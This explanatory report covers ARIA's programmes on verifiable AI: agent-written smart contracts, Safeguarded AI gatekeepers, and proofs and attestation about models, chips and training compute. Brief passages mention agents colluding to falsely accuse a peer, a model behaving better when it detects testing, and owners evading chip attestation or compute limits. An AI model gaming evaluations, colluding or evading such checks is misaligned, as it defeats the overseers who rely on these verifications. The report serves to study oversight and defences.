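The supplier's agent also has to limit how many questions it answers. Suppose a buyer knows that the footprint is between 0 and 2 kg and can ask for a proof against any limit. It could start with 1 kg and halve the remaining range each time. After seven questions it would know the footprint to within 0.016 kg, although each proof revealed only a yes or a no.

Financial stability is harder to prove. A bank could sign a firm's balance, and the firm could prove that its cash exceeded its debts on a certain date. But no proof about past records can show that the firm will survive until it delivers the components.

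CCTI hypothesises that cryptographic proofs will let agents reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not. It could test this by giving some agents the proofs and others only unsupported claims. But firms today usually have other options, such as ordinary audit certificates. A fairer test would include a third group of agents with those certificates, to show how much the new proofs add.

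The centre probably grew out of Kleppmann's discovery project, a review of cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data, because the subject is much the same. Jessica Man from Cambridge had already spoken at ARIA's October 2025 workshop on a related subject, cryptographically verifiable sustainability.

### Agents that write and keep contracts

Marro's discovery project with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa started from the idea that contracts let people who don't trust each other work together by penalising broken promises. The team studied whether AI agents based on language models could negotiate such an agreement and then write it as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Marro reports that pairs of agents could do both and that the contracts were useful, but he doesn't give a success rate in his account for ARIA.

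Such a contract can change the agents' incentives, for example by requiring a deposit. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both keep a deal and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent then does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose both pay a deposit of 3 into a smart contract that gives a cheat's deposit to the other agent. Cheating an honest partner earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping the deal. Being honest with a cheat earns 0 + 3 = 3, while cheating back earns only 1, because the agents just swap deposits. With any deposit above 2, each agent does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other does.

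This works only if the contract can detect who cheated. It can easily check whether a payment arrived on the same blockchain. To check whether a vial of medicine arrived cold, it needs a sensor, whose reading somebody could fake with an ice pack.

Marro goes too far when he says the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined". In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts on Ethereum, and took about $60 million worth of ether. Most of the network then agreed to overrule the code by rewriting the ledger to return the money.

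Marro wants to go beyond pairs to groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, and beyond contracts to whole systems for working together. His new project, Dovetail, has a similar aim. Groups have problems that pairs don't, such as collusion: if three agents settle disputes by majority vote, two can falsely accuse the third and split its deposit.

### The opportunity seeds

ARIA funds seeds outside its programmes, so their funding is in addition to the £49.8m. In June 2026 ARIA offered £10,000 to £500,000 per seed project, for up to three years. It expected to make about ten awards, costing about £5m at most, and then to keep a rolling call open.

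These seeds matter because the main programme includes little physical research. ARIA told applicants to Scaling Trust that a biological security method with no use for agents would fit better as a seed. Much of the original vision of extending security into the physical world therefore depends on a budget about a tenth the size of the programme's.

The merged space also contains 15 seeds from Nora Ammann's portfolio, which use mathematics to verify, understand and control AI systems. For example, the company Galois is building a large benchmark for the formal verification of software. Edoardo Manino at Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham are studying how to verify AI safety at the hardware level. Francis Rhys Ward has completed a project on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned even when a false answer would please its trainers.

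### Will the UK keep the value?

*Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords questioned Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, about the agency as a whole on 8 September 2026. The former science minister Paul Drayson asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners", which help to turn its research into companies, were based in the US. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners" and that investors abroad would end up with the best of ARIA's intellectual property.

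Fisher replied that these were world-class investors, and that ARIA required them to set up UK operations and invest all the money in the UK. She thought it mattered more that a young company "doesn't die" than where its investment came from. She also said keeping companies in the country was a job for the whole British research and business system, not only for ARIA.

Both have a point. A company that runs out of money is worth nothing to the UK, whoever owns it. But Drayson worried that a foreign firm could buy the company later, and a rule about where partners invest at the start doesn't prevent that. Fisher didn't consider this a large risk.

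Who buys the intellectual property matters less for Scaling Trust, because ARIA plans to give most of it away. ARIA requires teams to release their software under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let anyone use it commercially. An American AI company could build the tools into its products without buying a British firm or paying a licence fee.

Agents will need to deal with agents in other countries, so a security protocol that only British firms could use would be of little value even to those firms. The UK can still benefit from safer transactions and from having the people who best understand the tools nearby. ARIA wanted its research centres to have a UK base and its Arena partner to have or establish a UK presence. Overseas teams can win grants but must explain what they will contribute in the UK. At least three of the seven tooling projects have leaders at British universities.

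Those benefits may not spread far within the country. Most of the funding goes to Oxford, Cambridge and London, and Fisher told the Lords that "we are not where we want to be" on regional funding. Two of the three university-led tooling projects are at Cambridge.

The benefits to American companies became more sensitive when ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic. He resigned from ARIA before the hearing, after critics accused him of creating a conflict of interest. Fisher said she understood the concern and that ARIA had played no part in his decision.

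ARIA plans to judge the tooling teams partly by how many outside organisations adopt their work. That is a sensible measure for open-source software, but adoption by an American cloud company would count as much as adoption by a British hospital.

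## How does Safeguarded AI fit in, and what could be verified about AI systems and compute?

ARIA started Safeguarded AI in 2024, the year before it opened Trust Everything, Everywhere, and kept it in a separate space called Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed the programme there on 9 June 2026. ARIA had moved it into Trust Everything, Everywhere by 8 August, probably on 3 August, when Obadia and Ammann published the merged space's founding document.

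David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", was the programme's first director. He wanted to build what he called a gatekeeper. For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid, with a proof that the schedule kept the grid within safe limits, and a simple checker would reject any schedule without a valid proof. The programme was meant to show that this approach could pay for itself, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only with such a checker in place.

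### How the programme changed

The plan set aside £18m, almost a third of the £59m budget, for a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, he says every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have chosen no team.

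ARIA moved the £18m to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple also widened the tools' scope from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and "auditable multi-agent systems". This brought Safeguarded AI closer to the subject of Scaling Trust, months before ARIA put the two programmes in the same space.

Ammann helped run Safeguarded AI from the beginning and took over as director in spring 2026, while Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal result of fixed terms. ARIA still listed her as director in mid-October.

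*Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis Ammann published in May, gives another reason for the change. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a reasonable response, but it leaves much of the original problem to others. For example, a verified firewall can protect a water company from a dangerous AI system, but it doesn't make that system less dangerous.

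Safeguarded AI's first large test is in cybersecurity, where ARIA is giving a total of £22m to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in December 2027, so teams that started in October have time for about eight sprints.

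The case for trying this now is mostly that AI could reduce the work verification takes. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another. Models have improved a great deal since then, although most benchmark tasks are far smaller than an operating system.

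As with AI-written security protocols, each proof is only as good as its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Such omissions are much harder to notice in the specification of a power grid.

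### Where the two programmes meet

Safeguarded AI is about whether a system meets its specification, and Scaling Trust is about how parties who distrust each other can check claims and keep agreements. Many buyers need both. Suppose a supplier has proved that its software for hospital infusion pumps never exceeds the prescribed dose. The hospital also needs to know that its pumps run this software, and not a later version with a hurried change. It could check in four steps:

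1. The supplier hands over the specification, the source code and the proof, and the hospital's computer checks the proof.
2. The hospital turns the source code into machine code with a compiler that has its own proof of correctness. CompCert, which is on Ammann's reading list, is one.
3. The hospital computes the hash of that machine code.
4. Each pump's chip attests to the hash of the program it loaded, and the hospital compares the two.

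Without the compiler in step 2, the hospital would have a proof about one program and an attestation about another. Ammann raises this problem in her thesis, writing that an outsider needs good reason to believe a proof "actually pertains to the system in question", and that existing work on zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware would need adapting for this purpose.

The supplier may also want to keep its code secret. *zkPi*, a 2024 paper by Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh, offers a partial solution and is on the reading list in ARIA's original document for the space. Its system lets somebody show in zero knowledge that they hold a valid proof in Lean, a widely used proof language. In tests, it could do this for about 58% of the theorems in one standard Lean library and 14% in another, with a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem. Proofs about commercial software can be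 far longer than the proofs in these libraries.

Formal verification can also help attestation. Ammann's list of possible targets includes firmware, processor designs and cryptographic libraries, so her programme could remove some of the flaws that would make an attestation worthless.

The same combination could help support claims about AI systems. The profile *Nora Ammann* from MATS, a research training programme, describes her work as laying the foundations for "independently verifiable claims" about AI and its infrastructure, from secure silicon and software to coordination between organisations. Some of these claims are much easier to support than others.

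### Did this model produce this output?

A customer usually can't tell which model answered a question, and a company could switch to a cheaper one at busy times without telling anyone. The original document for the space listed "verifiable LLM weights" among its possible applications. A company could provide these by publishing a commitment to its weights, which binds it to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, it would then send a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt.

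Such proofs are quick to check partly because most of a model's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking their product. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company claims that A × B has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The checker picks a random column of numbers, say (1, 2).
2. It multiplies B by this column to get (17, 23), then A by the result to get (63, 143).
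3. It multiplies the claimed answer by the same column and also gets (63, 143), so the claim passes.

If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given (63, 145). If the numbers are drawn from a large enough range, a wrong answer almost never passes. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. Zero-knowledge systems use related shortcuts while keeping the weights hidden.

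Producing the proof takes most of the computation. Tiancheng Xie and colleagues reported in *zkPyTorch* (2025) that their system needed about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer that normally takes seconds would need more than eight hours of proving. Extra processors could shorten the wait, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

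Secure hardware adds much less computing overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput by 4% to 8%. For most commercial purposes, it probably makes sense to accept having to trust the chip's maker in return for the lower overhead, and to use full zero-knowledge proofs only for small models or a few important answers.

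Neither method shows that the answer is true. The company could also generate 50 answers and send the one it likes best, which would still be a genuine output of the model. To prevent this, the company would have to commit in advance to the random numbers the model uses to choose words.

### Is this software running on this chip?

Attestation supports this claim directly and adds very little overhead, since the chip only has to compute a hash and a signature. For an AI system, the hash should cover the standing instructions and surrounding code as well as the weights, because a company can change a model's behaviour considerably by rewriting its instructions without changing the weights.

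The main objection is that an owner with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its secure hardware, and in AI the owner is often the party whose claims need checking. A government checking a rival's data centre, for example, has to worry about the owner itself, whereas a bank renting a cloud server mostly worries about dishonest employees and other customers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes hardware designed for this problem. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor how an AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure around both would protect them from tampering. The design would be open source, so rival countries could inspect it, and its rules could change over time. Because this is a proposal for future hardware, its real cost and strength are unknown.

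Chips may not need to be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect tampering. Suppose an owner needs to alter 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to hide a forbidden project. An inspector who examines 50 chips at random has about a 0.5% chance of missing all the altered ones. This works if tampering leaves a visible mark and the owner lets the inspector in. Giving each chip its own key also helps, because an owner who extracts one key can then forge statements from only that chip.

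Inspectors can also compare the attestations with evidence that doesn't come from the chips, such as electricity use and purchase records. All these replies work best for a large, known data centre whose owner has agreed to inspections, and are much weaker for a few privately owned machines.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a 2025 policy report for the Institute for Progress, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that AI chips could produce highly reliable evidence of how people develop and use AI, and could also enforce rules against misuse. The United States could then export chips more widely, because buyers could prove that they were keeping to the terms. Ammann published the report in a personal capacity while working at ARIA, so it is not a statement of the agency's plans.

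Using chips to enforce rules is more contentious than using them to provide evidence. A chip that blocks forbidden workloads gives power to whoever writes the rules, and a buyer abroad may reasonably fear that those rules will change after the purchase. Open designs would let the buyer see the rules, but someone would still have to decide who may update them.

### Did a training run stay within its declared compute?

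Governments might want to check this because limiting computing power is one way to limit how large a model somebody can train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An inspector can compare this with the hardware's capacity. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in about 18 days. Guarantee processors could keep signed records of the work each chip did. If the records showed 30 days of full use, the developer would have to account for the other 12 days.

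The records can show that the declared chips did a certain amount of work, but proving that no more work was done also requires evidence that no other chips contributed. The nuclear warhead protocol on Obadia's reading list has the same limit, because it can confirm that a warhead is genuine but can't find one that the host country never presents for inspection. Inspectors would need to track chips from the factory onwards, and even a good register would miss smuggled or secretly made chips.

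Developers can also exploit the definition of a training run. They might split the work into several declared runs, or start with a model that somebody else trained. They might use a large model to write training data for a smaller one and count only the compute used to train the smaller model. A treaty or law would have to specify which compute counts towards the total in each case.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a model came from a particular training procedure without disclosing the data, but they are still far too slow for large models. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The model in the example above has 7,000 times as many parameters, and training it would take a very large number of steps.

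In a method that needs less computation, the developer saves copies of the model during training. An inspector picks a few stretches of training at random, reruns each from one copy to the next, and checks whether the results match the saved copies closely enough. This takes a small fraction of the original run's computation, but the inspector needs access to the weights and data, perhaps inside secure hardware that both sides trust. The method also can't detect a second model that the developer trained elsewhere.

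### Does the model behave safely?

Formal proof works best here when people can state safety as a limit on numbers. For example, an AI controller might keep a bioreactor near 37°C. Each minute, it halves the difference from 37°C, while outside conditions can raise or lower the temperature by at most 1°C. If the difference starts at 2°C or less, it is still at most 2°C a minute later (half of 2, plus 1). The temperature therefore stays between 35°C and 39°C for as long as the controller runs.

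The range of 35°C to 39°C is a simple example of what engineers call a certificate, because anyone can check that the system never leaves it with a line of arithmetic. For a complicated system controlled by a neural network, another AI system can search for the certificate and a small program can check it. Ammann wants the toolkit to support such certificates, along with limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The bioreactor proof would still fail in practice if somebody left a door open and the outside air changed the temperature by 3°C in a minute.

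General-purpose chatbots are much harder to verify, because nobody has a formula for "does not help with a dangerous request" that covers every language and every way of disguising the request. Developers therefore rely mostly on tests. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The estimate may also not hold in real use, because attackers don't choose their requests at random and a model might behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

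Cryptography and secure hardware can make such tests more credible, but not more thorough. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that outsiders often can't be sure that a developer evaluated the model in question or left it unchanged afterwards. Attestation could address both problems by showing that the tested model and the model in use have the same hash.

Testing AI models is also difficult because evaluators don't want to show developers their questions and developers don't want to hand over their weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Confidential testing therefore already looks practical for at least some evaluations.

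A developer could instead prove something about the model's surroundings. If an agent runs inside verified software that lets it reach only three approved websites, nobody has to predict what the agent will try. For today's models, this is a much more realistic use of formal verification than a proof about their weights. The agent can still do harm within the limits, as with the wallet that refuses payments above £50, and a person may still follow its bad advice.

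### What ARIA funds and what others could reuse

| Claim | Closest work that ARIA funds | What outsiders could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| This model produced this output | Self-proving models, which show that an answer is correct but not which model gave it | Methods for producing and checking proofs |
| This software runs on this chip | Secure-hardware sandboxes for agents; verified software and hardware | Verified firmware and cryptographic libraries, if teams choose those targets |
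| Training stayed within declared compute | Neither programme has this as a stated aim | Chip fingerprints and tamper-evident materials |
| This model behaves safely | Formal certification of AI agents; software that contains agents | Containment tools and certificate checkers |

The sandboxes belong to ARIA's Scaling Trust projects. Alessandro Abate leads SAINT, the work on certifying agents, at Oxford as part of ARIA's theory research for Safeguarded AI. Ammann also named the infrastructure behind AI training, testing and use as a promising target when she invited teams to apply for the cybersecurity funding. Manino and Giacobbe's seed project on verifying AI safety at the hardware level is the closest project in the space to Ammann's own writing about chips.

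ARIA has also chosen eleven seed projects on verification in the physical world. One uses quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, to make unclonable fingerprints. Another puts markers deep inside manufactured components to prove where they came from, and a third aims to verify remote scientific instruments. None of the eleven has a title about AI models or data centres, but a government that wanted to seal and identify AI chips could adapt some of their methods.

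Independent auditors are likely to be early users of any methods that work. MINT Research reports that AVERI, an organisation Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has defined four levels of assurance for audits of advanced AI. An auditor could use Safeguarded AI's toolkit without asking ARIA for permission, since work on the tools is open source or permissively licensed by default. The physical methods will need more adaptation, because a marker designed for a spare part would have to survive years inside a hot server, and inspectors would need a way to read it without shutting down the data centre.
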